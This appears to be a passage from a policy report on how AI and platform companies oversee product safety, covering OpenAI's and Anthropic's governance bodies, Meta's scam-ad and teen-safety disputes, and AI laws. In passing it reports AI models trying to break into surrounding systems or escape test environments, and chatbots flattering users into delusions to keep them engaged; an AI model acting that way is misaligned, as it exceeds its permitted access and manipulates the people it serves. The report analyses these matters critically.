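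All of these decisions concerned cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Those harms can hurt the company within days, since a hacked business can call the police and an agent that escapes its test environment may damage its maker's systems. Flattery and compulsive use don't threaten a company in that way, so a company willing to pause over the first kind of risk might not pause over the second.

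### Who controls each safeguard

The table compares three oversight bodies and two written policies. It uses Anthropic's 2023 description of its Trust, whose terms may have changed since.

| Safeguard | Who appoints its members | Can it stop a launch? | Who can remove or change it | Does it cover engagement harms? | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Probably the nonprofit's board | Yes | Probably the same board | Unclear | At least two delayed models |
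| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | No members; managers apply it | Yes | OpenAI | No | Delays to Astra |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Only through directors it elects | Trustees with the company's agreement, or a large majority of shareholders | Not specifically | None known |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | No members; managers apply it | Managers can delay one | Anthropic's board | No | Computing power for extra filters |
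| Meta Oversight Board | Trustees of a fund that Meta set up | No | The same trustees, for misconduct | Only through individual posts and advice | At least $280 million in funding |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal powers of the three bodies. It belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its powers appear in agreements OpenAI made with two state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt even a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

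The agreement is also meant to remove the conflict of interest directly. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. This is a stronger commitment than a promise in a blog post, because OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

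The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" at the time because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has since appeared in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of how OpenAI has kept to the agreements.

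Kolter also said that the company hadn't pushed back. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that cost little. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which models the committee delayed and for how long.

The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to give the nonprofit a second director who wasn't on the company's board. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a major customer. The committee's members work part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had staff of its own.

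California's agreement doesn't specify who chooses or removes the committee's members. The nonprofit has to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before replacing a member who often objects.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion, so a decision that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion that it could otherwise give away. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore stockholders' profits, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer nonprofit would do more for humanity.

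For conflicts like Acme's, the most important uncertainty is what counts as "safety and security". The agreement commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers but doesn't mention flattery, dependence or time spent. The committee could argue that a chatbot which encourages delusions is a safety issue. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, would offer little support for that argument because it no longer covers manipulation (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Neither the company's post-mortem on the sycophantic update nor the New York Times investigation describes any role the committee played.

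### Anthropic's Trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Those directors can replace the chief executive, but the Trust itself can't block a model. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who then elect their successors to one-year terms. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of its board.

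That gives the trustees more independence than OpenAI's committee but less direct control. Suppose Acme had such a trust and was about to release its flattering chatbot. The trustees would have to learn about the plan and persuade their chosen directors to overrule management before the launch. They could also choose directors who already cared about such harms, but outsiders would struggle to see the effect. No public record shows the Trust stopping or delaying a product.

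Under the 2023 terms, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 could make such a change more or less likely. Thousands of scattered shareholders may find it harder to organise a majority than a few large investors would, but they may also care less about the company's mission than its early investors.

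Since the listing, managers also see the company's market value change every day. Anthropic's value closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, Nolan reported. Nothing suggests that safety caused the fall, though a manager who wants to delay a model now has to consider how investors will react the same day, and employees who own shares will notice too. However, Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors can't easily complain that they weren't told the company might slow down.

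Anthropic has sometimes given up business over its own rules. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation, although a second case was still pending. Anthropic risked a defence contract worth up to $200 million and work for other agencies. However, the rule concerned a few powerful customers, and dropping it would not have made ordinary users come back more often.

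### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of these bodies set up for a social platform, but it reviews posts rather than products. Meta chose its first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. A separate trust funded by Meta formally appoints members and can remove them for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for their decisions.

The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on whether to remove or restore particular posts. The board can recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta can decline them. The board has no power over the choices that mattered most in the teenagers' cases, such as whether to make accounts private or hide like counts.

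In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board examined cross-check, a system that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and important business partners extra review before Meta could remove them. The board concluded that the system seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part. That is a fairly good record for advice, although the count gives a minor change in wording the same weight as an expensive change to the system.

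In June 2025, the board also ruled on a post similar to a scam ad, ordering Meta to remove a faked video of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. It found that Meta was probably leaving up a significant amount of similar material, because ordinary reviewers weren't allowed to enforce the relevant rule. The board had found part of the problem from a single post five months before the leak about Meta's scam revenue, but it couldn't demand the revenue figures or change the guardrail.

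Meta can also change its policies without the Oversight Board's approval. In January 2025, it ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board complained afterwards that the company had announced the changes hastily.

### Why companies weaken their promises

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under this policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, including filters, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. These filters cost the company money to run. In an earlier study by the company, similar filters increased computing costs by about 24%.

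In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise of an automatic pause. The new version commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk. It still includes a promise to delay development, but in narrower circumstances. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) presents the change as a retreat under competitive pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this view some support when he told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

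Anthropic also argued that the old rule hadn't worked as intended. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and no single company could implement some of the security measures the policy would eventually require. A rule that nobody can meet may lead staff to interpret test results generously so that work can continue. Publishing an honest report about an unsolved risk could then be safer than pretending to have solved it.

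Both explanations can be true, but each would lead a company to replace its rule differently. Suppose Acme has promised to stop any release that significantly increases complaints, then discovers that its tests are too small to detect an increase. If it wants a better rule, it will run larger tests and keep the promise to stop, but if it wants fewer delays, it will promise only to "consider" complaints. By this standard, Anthropic's revision looks partly like a retreat, because managers now have more freedom to continue. But about six months later the company paused training for several weeks, so it was still willing to stop when it saw a specific danger.

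Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would make any such change public and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The clause limits the competitive harm to OpenAI if it alone keeps strict safeguards, but if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower everyone's standards.

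The framework also didn't specify safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model got there. OpenAI then rated Astra "Critical" before updating the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising. OpenAI did add substantial protections, and reported that Astra made no attempts to break into surrounding systems in a test where an older model tried 56% of the time. But the same company wrote the safeguards, judged them sufficient and earned money from the release.

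Legal enforcement can give companies another reason to promise less. California can now penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety plan. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking its plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate plan for complying with such laws. According to Not For Private Gain, that plan is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. For example, it says only that the company "may" seek outside input, and it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally. A company's lawyers would recommend such caution even if its managers intended to do more.

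### Advertising and subscriptions

A company can also avoid some conflicts by choosing how it earns money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began the following month with adults in the United States using the free version or its cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers wouldn't influence answers or see users' conversations. It also promised to label ads, place them below the answers, and show none near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics.

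Outsiders can test part of that promise. They could ask ChatGPT the same 1,000 shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. That comparison might not detect a change in the underlying model, because both groups may be using the same one. If engineers trained that shared model to keep people talking, accounts without ads would get the more engaging answers too.

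Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over the ads as the test began, expected the first ads to follow these rules, but not necessarily later ones. In a New York Times essay, Hitzig wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, which could make ads unusually manipulative. Hitzig proposed alternatives to written principles, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access for everyone else, or giving an independent body binding power over how OpenAI uses personal data.

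Anthropic promised that month to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It argued that even ads placed apart from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people use the chatbot and how often they return. It then advertised the promise during the Super Bowl, which would make breaking it more embarrassing. But Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses, so it was giving up much less than OpenAI would have. It also left open the possibility of changing its mind, saying it would explain its reasons if it did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a weaker commitment in January, when he said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot.

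A company that charges for subscriptions doesn't earn more from each extra minute of use, but it still profits from keeping the customer. Suppose each conversation costs Acme 5 cents to run. If ads bring in 7 cents per conversation, Acme makes $2 a month from a user who has 100 conversations and $4 from one who has 200. If users instead pay $20 a month, Acme makes $15 from the first and only $10 from the second, so it would prefer that subscribers talked less.

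Now suppose flattery raises the share of subscribers who renew each month from 90% to 92%, and increases their use from 100 to 120 conversations. The average subscriber then stays for 12.5 months instead of ten. Monthly profit per subscriber falls from $15 to $14, but total profit per subscriber rises from $150 to $175, so Acme still gains from flattery.

OpenAI's history supports this because ChatGPT had no ads when the company released its sycophantic update or when it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

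Selling to businesses may reduce the conflict further. An employer that pays for a chatbot wants its staff to finish their work and has no reason to want them to become attached to the chatbot. Investors' concern about business customers also helped stop ChatGPT's erotic feature. But a business might want a chatbot that talks to its customers to be manipulative, as in El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches.

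### Pay that depends on safety

Shareholders who want Meta to link executives' pay to child safety are trying to correct the two-task problem. If safety goals determined a fifth of an executive's $2 million target bonus, failing all of them would cost the executive $400,000. Meeting Meta's growth goals could earn the same executive nearly $1 billion in share awards, about 2,500 times as much, so a serious scheme would have to tie those awards to safety too.

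The choice of measure matters just as much. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives a safety bonus because its overall accident statistics were good, and it described the year as its best for safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. A platform could repeat this mistake by rewarding executives for the number of scam ads removed.

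A study by Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor is more encouraging. It found that emissions fell and company value rose after large American companies tied executives' pay to social and environmental goals between 2004 and 2013. But the companies chose when to adopt such pay, and may have done so when they had already decided to improve. Emissions are also easier to measure than dependence on a chatbot. No comparable study has tested pay tied to safety at platforms or AI companies.

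### Product tests that must report harm

Acme could require every A/B test to report a measure of harm next to the measure of growth. Airbnb, the home rental company, has similar software, which checks whether a test that improves one team's numbers has damaged another important measure and sends doubtful cases for review. Airbnb's engineers wrote in 2021 that the software flagged about 25 tests a month out of thousands. After discussion, the company launched about 80% of the flagged tests and stopped the rest, roughly five a month.

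That shows an automatic check can stop launches, but Airbnb's measures included revenue, which managers already wanted to protect. Facebook faced a harder case in 2020, when it trained software to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". According to The New York Times, people saw fewer such posts but also opened Facebook less often. Managers had seen the harm measure but still gave priority to engagement, approving a weaker version that didn't reduce visits. Reporting harm to managers therefore changes little unless someone has decided beforehand how much harm would stop the launch.

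Such a rule also has to account for chance. With 11 complaints against 10 in Acme's test, the true complaint rate could be anywhere from about half the old rate to more than two and a half times it. If Acme blocks only releases proven harmful, it will almost never block one. But if it demands proof that complaints haven't risen by more than 10%, it will have to run much larger tests or stop releasing new versions.

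Acme could partly solve this problem by keeping a small group of users on an old version for a year. Suppose it releases ten updates, each of which raises complaints by 5%. No single test would detect a 5% rise, but together the updates would increase complaints by 63%. Among 100,000 users, the old version would produce about 43 complaints a month and the new one about 71, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But users kept on the old version would miss a year of improvements, and Acme would find out about the harm only after most people had experienced it.

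## Laws, liability and court-ordered audits

A company can drop its own safety rules when they become expensive, but not a law or a court order. It can still lobby against one, ask for more time, or obey it only in the country where it applies. Meta did all three over scam ads, according to internal documents cited in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished.

### Taiwan's fines for unverified ads

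In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but its progress didn't satisfy the regulators. In 2024, they extended verification to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. They estimated that 18% of its advertising there, about $342 million a year, broke Meta's own rules, which implies total ad sales of about $1.9 billion a year. Even if Meta kept half of that as profit, fines on about 5,300 ads a year would have erased it. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

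A fine this large can deter a company even if regulators miss almost every violation. If they caught one unverified scam ad in 1,000, the fine would still average $180 per ad. Meta earned about $1.30 per thousand showings of a high-risk scam ad, so an ad would need nearly 140,000 showings to bring in $180. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations, so the threat of fines evidently mattered much more than the fines themselves.

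Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation ads by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in markets where it was mandatory.

Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. Besides requiring verification, Taiwan had built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and worked with companies to detect scams. The ministry's figures cover two kinds of scam over about a year, while Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general.

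If the figures were comparable, verification would have reduced 100 scam ads to 71, and everything else would have had to remove another 67. Most of the decline therefore probably came from the other measures or from slower effects of verification. The ministry had a reason to make its law look effective. Meta didn't want to pay for verification, which gave it a reason to doubt the measure, but it ran its tests for internal use, so its 29% figure is more believable than one in a press release.

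Meta also found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, which suggests that a modest effect is about right. If half of all ads came from unverified advertisers and those ads were twice as likely to break the rules, verification that made them no worse than the rest would cut rule-breaking ads by a third. An identity check can't do much more than that when many verified advertisers also break the rules.

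Some of the blocked ads also moved abroad. Many scammers advertise in several countries, and when Meta's system couldn't show an ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often elsewhere. If a scammer splits $1,000 equally across five countries and one blocks the ads, the system can spend $250 instead of $200 in each of the other four. Meta then earns as much as before, and about as many people see the scam.

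Meta recovered much of its lost revenue this way, and staff noted that the harm would move too. They didn't estimate what share of it moved, so Taiwan's figures can't show how much fraud fell worldwide. Staff concluded that scammers would keep shifting between countries unless Meta "enforced globally".

### Why Meta didn't verify everyone

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion to introduce. Blocking those who remained unverified might also reduce its total revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at its 2024 sales. Unverified advertisers brought in 45% of its ad revenue that year, so even in the worst case Meta expected to keep or replace nearly nine-tenths of the revenue from them.

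Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. Staff knew it would reduce scams, and a 2022 analysis had found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

Competition doesn't explain the decision very well. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90%. Meta was declining to match its main rival, whereas Acme would have had to give up a feature that Bolt kept. A company that works with Google told Meta that verification would cost at least $20 per advertiser. One document called this too expensive, but Stone said Meta had turned the company down because its process took too long.

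In November 2024, Meta's policy staff proposed announcing that the company would verify everyone. Acting before the law required it would let Meta spread the work over time and "set our own definitions of verification". They planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, then postponed it and later cancelled it. A document noted that the leadership had changed its mind but gave no reason.

Meta took what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Its staff had a "playbook" for delaying such laws. A year before they expected regulation, they would announce a voluntary scheme and ask the authorities to see how it worked. Six months later, they would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a law came anyway, they would ask for an extension.

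In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that verification was one of many ways to protect investors.

Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation and said that verification was "not a silver bullet". Meta's 29% figure supports the second point. Much of the playbook is also ordinary lobbying. A voluntary scheme can be a fair experiment if the company and the regulator agree beforehand what result would count as failure, but the published documents don't mention such an agreement.

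Meta has since changed course, at least partly. In March 2026 it set a target of earning 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year. It did so after the leak and after more governments had begun asking questions, so outside pressure probably led to the change after the staff's own proposal had failed to.

### Cleaning up the regulators' searches

Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search its ads by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would require verification. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted the suspicious results. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

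Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't require verification. The ministry responsible declined to comment, so it is unclear how much the cleaner results influenced the decision. Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, India and Brazil.

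Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect people from those ads. But suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches return 100 of them. Once staff delete those 100, the searches return nothing, although 99% of the scam ads are still running.

A regulator can avoid this problem by sampling ads at random or by using search terms that the company can't predict. The engineers who re-checked factories in Gujarat took a similar precaution by arriving unannounced.

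### Making banks or platforms repay victims

A government can also make the company pay for the damage and let it decide how to reduce it. According to one internal analysis, such rules in Europe and Britain could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion. If verification reduced scam losses by 29%, it would save Meta at most $2.7 billion of that. Meta would then have a reason to look for cheaper or more effective measures, including ones that no regulator had thought of.

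Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half. This gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. But a platform that showed the scam ad pays nothing under this rule, even though Meta's products were involved in more than half of British payment-scam losses in 2023.

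European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 on rules under which a bank that has repaid a defrauded customer could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This would make ignoring reports expensive, which matters because Meta's staff once estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. But a platform would have much less reason to look for scams that nobody had reported.

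Repayment rules also have drawbacks. A platform that has to cover every loss will block honest advertisers more often, and some customers may take less care if they know they will get their money back. Britain lets payment firms deduct up to £100 from each claim and refuse to repay customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

### What Meta pays under the 2026 consent judgment

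On 26 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment that ended the states' case over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the judgment and the settlement agreement attached to it, whose exhibits list these amounts:

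| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66bn | $5.02bn |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08bn | None |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46bn | None |
| Total | $12.19bn | $5.02bn |

Meta could therefore pay at most $17.21 billion. Meta (2026) announced a higher total of about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, and Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) repeated those figures. Some of the difference may be due to Texas, which Meta lists as a participating state. Texas isn't a party to the judgment but, according to PPC Land, may still join.

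Each guaranteed instalment is about $1.17 billion, a little less than Meta earned every two days in the second quarter of 2026. Meta owes that money whatever it does next, so the payments themselves won't make its next product decision safer. Meta and other companies may still learn from them what a similar case could cost.

Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if its rivals Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent time limits and age checks, whether through a settlement, a law or an audited voluntary scheme. The condition also requires any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion to owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional share.

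On the day of the settlement, Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Acme and Bolt faced the same problem. But Meta would owe an extra $5 billion if the two companies joined. Either equal rules are worth more than that to Meta, or it doubts that its rivals will accept them.

Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Scientific American that TikTok and YouTube had "every incentive" to join Meta's settlement rather than face a lawsuit from the states. He was more cautious in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), noting that the companies might object to the design changes or the price.

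Under the agreement, a new app can also count as a rival that has to adopt the rules if it attracts at least 5 million American teenagers for an average of 30 minutes a day. But the definition leaves out AI chatbots, so if teenagers spend the time they save on a companion chatbot, nothing in the agreement will limit that use.

### Limits on teenagers' use

By late February 2027, Meta has to limit under-18s to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and block their access to both apps between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can loosen these settings. Meta also has to mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, and prompt teenagers to pause after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

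The daily limit has large exceptions, since it doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta therefore has a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos, though it can't recommend them to someone who has just reached the limit. Teenagers can choose a feed without personal recommendations, but infinite scroll remains. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* that neither side in a voluntary settlement gets everything it wanted.

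If the rivals join, the night block will run from 10pm to 7am and each app will have a limit of one hour. The California Attorney General's Office describes the new limit as a reduction from two hours to one. That is true for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but the combined limit stays at two hours, so someone who uses both apps could still spend an hour on each.

All of this depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. According to the internal estimate in the school districts' case, 30% to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults. If Meta uses an outside company's age checks, by August 2027 they must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods are allowed somewhat more mistakes at first. Cutting the error rate from 35% to 10% would bring another 250,000 of every million older teenagers under the limits.

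Nobody can yet say whether the judgment has helped teenagers, since most of the changes aren't due until 2027. To find out, researchers would need to measure teenagers' time on other apps as well as on Meta's. They would also need to ask about unwanted advances and other bad experiences, which may not fall in proportion to time spent.

### Who checks Meta's compliance

The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages. Meta can withhold legally privileged material, but must describe what it withheld and why. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement. New Mexico, which took its case to judgment instead of settling, has no such auditor to enforce its court order.

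A bipartisan committee of up to six state attorneys general chooses the auditor jointly with Meta. The two sides had until late October 2026 to agree, after which the matter would go to dispute resolution. Joint selection gives the states more control than Gujarat's regulator had when each factory hired its own auditor. But Meta still has a say in the choice and pays for the audit, and both features weakened the Gujarat audits. The terms that PPC Land describes also don't include a second team to repeat the auditor's measurements.

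The auditor reports to the committee once a year. Meta sees a draft first and has 30 days to comment. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to prepare a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding, though the court can enforce the judgment itself.

The public will get only a summary of each report. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore probably won't see the data they need to judge the platform for themselves. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to require a measurable reduction in harm. As written, Meta could comply with it by introducing every feature correctly, even if teenagers had as many bad experiences as before.

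The judgment also bans Meta from making misleading claims about its teen safety features, but the auditor may not examine that part. To enforce it, a state needs the agreement of most of the committee and has to give Meta 30 days' notice. The auditor leaves after the fifth annual report, but most of the terms last ten years, so Meta will be responsible for its own compliance for roughly the second half unless a state or the court looks into it.

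In its announcement, Meta also promised another outside check, an independent research foundation that would receive data from consenting users. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the judgment or the settlement agreement. Meta may well set it up, but the states could not use those documents to enforce the promise.

### Compliance officers and audits in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess serious risks every year, including risks to minors and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

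Article 41 requires each company to have a compliance department that is independent of the staff who run the product. Its head must be a senior manager with enough authority and resources to do the job, who reports directly to the company's top management body and can't be dismissed without that body's approval. In principle, these rules prevent a business head with growth targets from suppressing objections, the kind of interference that occurred at Wells Fargo when an executive told a colleague to stop talking to the chief risk officer.

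But Article 41 gives the head of compliance no veto. If it had applied to Instagram in 2020, a compliance officer could have taken the case for private teenage accounts directly to Meta's leaders, who could still have sided with the growth team. Dodd-Frank similarly required American banks to have risk officers and committees, but these didn't clearly reduce risk.

Under Article 37, each platform also has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm can't have sold the platform related consulting in the previous 12 months. It also can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, and its auditors still produced false readings. European platforms also choose their own auditors, while Meta has to share that choice in the United States.

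The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Under the Commission's rules, failing a single duty makes the overall opinion "negative", so that opinion shows little about how serious the failure was. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports lacked an independent view where it would have been most useful.

The Commission's own investigations have produced more specific charges. In April 2026, it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to keep under-13s off its apps. In July, it issued preliminary findings on addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The finding on scam ads followed in December. Meta can contest all three, so they aren't proof that it broke the law. But if the problems are as serious as the Commission believes, compliance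 officers and auditors should have caught them earlier.

The Commission has been slower to punish. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, two years after opening the case. One violation was that X's ad library made it hard for outsiders to examine the ads. The maximum fine for Meta would be about $12 billion.

### State laws on AI

American states have passed laws that bear on AI companies' conflicts of interest. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover catastrophes, while California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

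| Law | In force from | Main duties | Harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclose that a chatbot is AI, follow a suicide protocol, protect minors | Self-harm, deception and sexual content for minors |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic risks |
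| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |

SB 53's full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. SB 53 would probably not cover 60 deaths that a flattering chatbot contributed to in separate conversations.

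SB 53's whistleblower protection has the same gap. It could protect an OpenAI employee who reported that a model might help build a weapon, but probably not a tester who reported that ChatGPT was flattering people into delusions. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the tester if the company was breaking some other law.

The fines are small for the largest companies. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company would have to commit hundreds of violations before its fines approached the amount at stake in delaying a model. Managers may worry more about publicity, since business customers could read that a supplier had broken its own safety plan.

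Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much those audits find will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors have to check. If an auditor only compares a company's conduct with its published plan, the company can pass by promising less in the plan.

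SB 243 comes much closer to Acme's conflict. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions.

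A three-hour interval is far longer than the 15 minutes in Meta's settlement. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, adults used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so most people would never see the reminder. The few who did would be the heaviest users, who may need it most, but there is little evidence that it makes them stop.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. That might have covered a chatbot hinting that it had one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiment on companion apps. Legislators removed this clause and a requirement for outside audits before they passed the law.

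SB 243's penalties may matter more than the other laws' because they grow with the number of victims. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. If 100,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million. But flattery itself isn't a violation, so Acme could still release its new version to adults without violating the law.

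### The case for and against strict liability

Courts usually make a company pay for accidental harm only if it was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule many places have for people who keep tigers. The idea has gained support because AI agents have broken into outside systems, but it could also apply to chatbots that flatter people.

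Suppose Acme's flattering version would bring in an extra $10 million and do $12 million of harm to users. If Acme ran its industry's usual tests, a court might decide that it wasn't negligent. Acme would then pay nothing and keep the $10 million. Under strict liability it would owe $12 million, so it would do better to hold the release back or fix the model.

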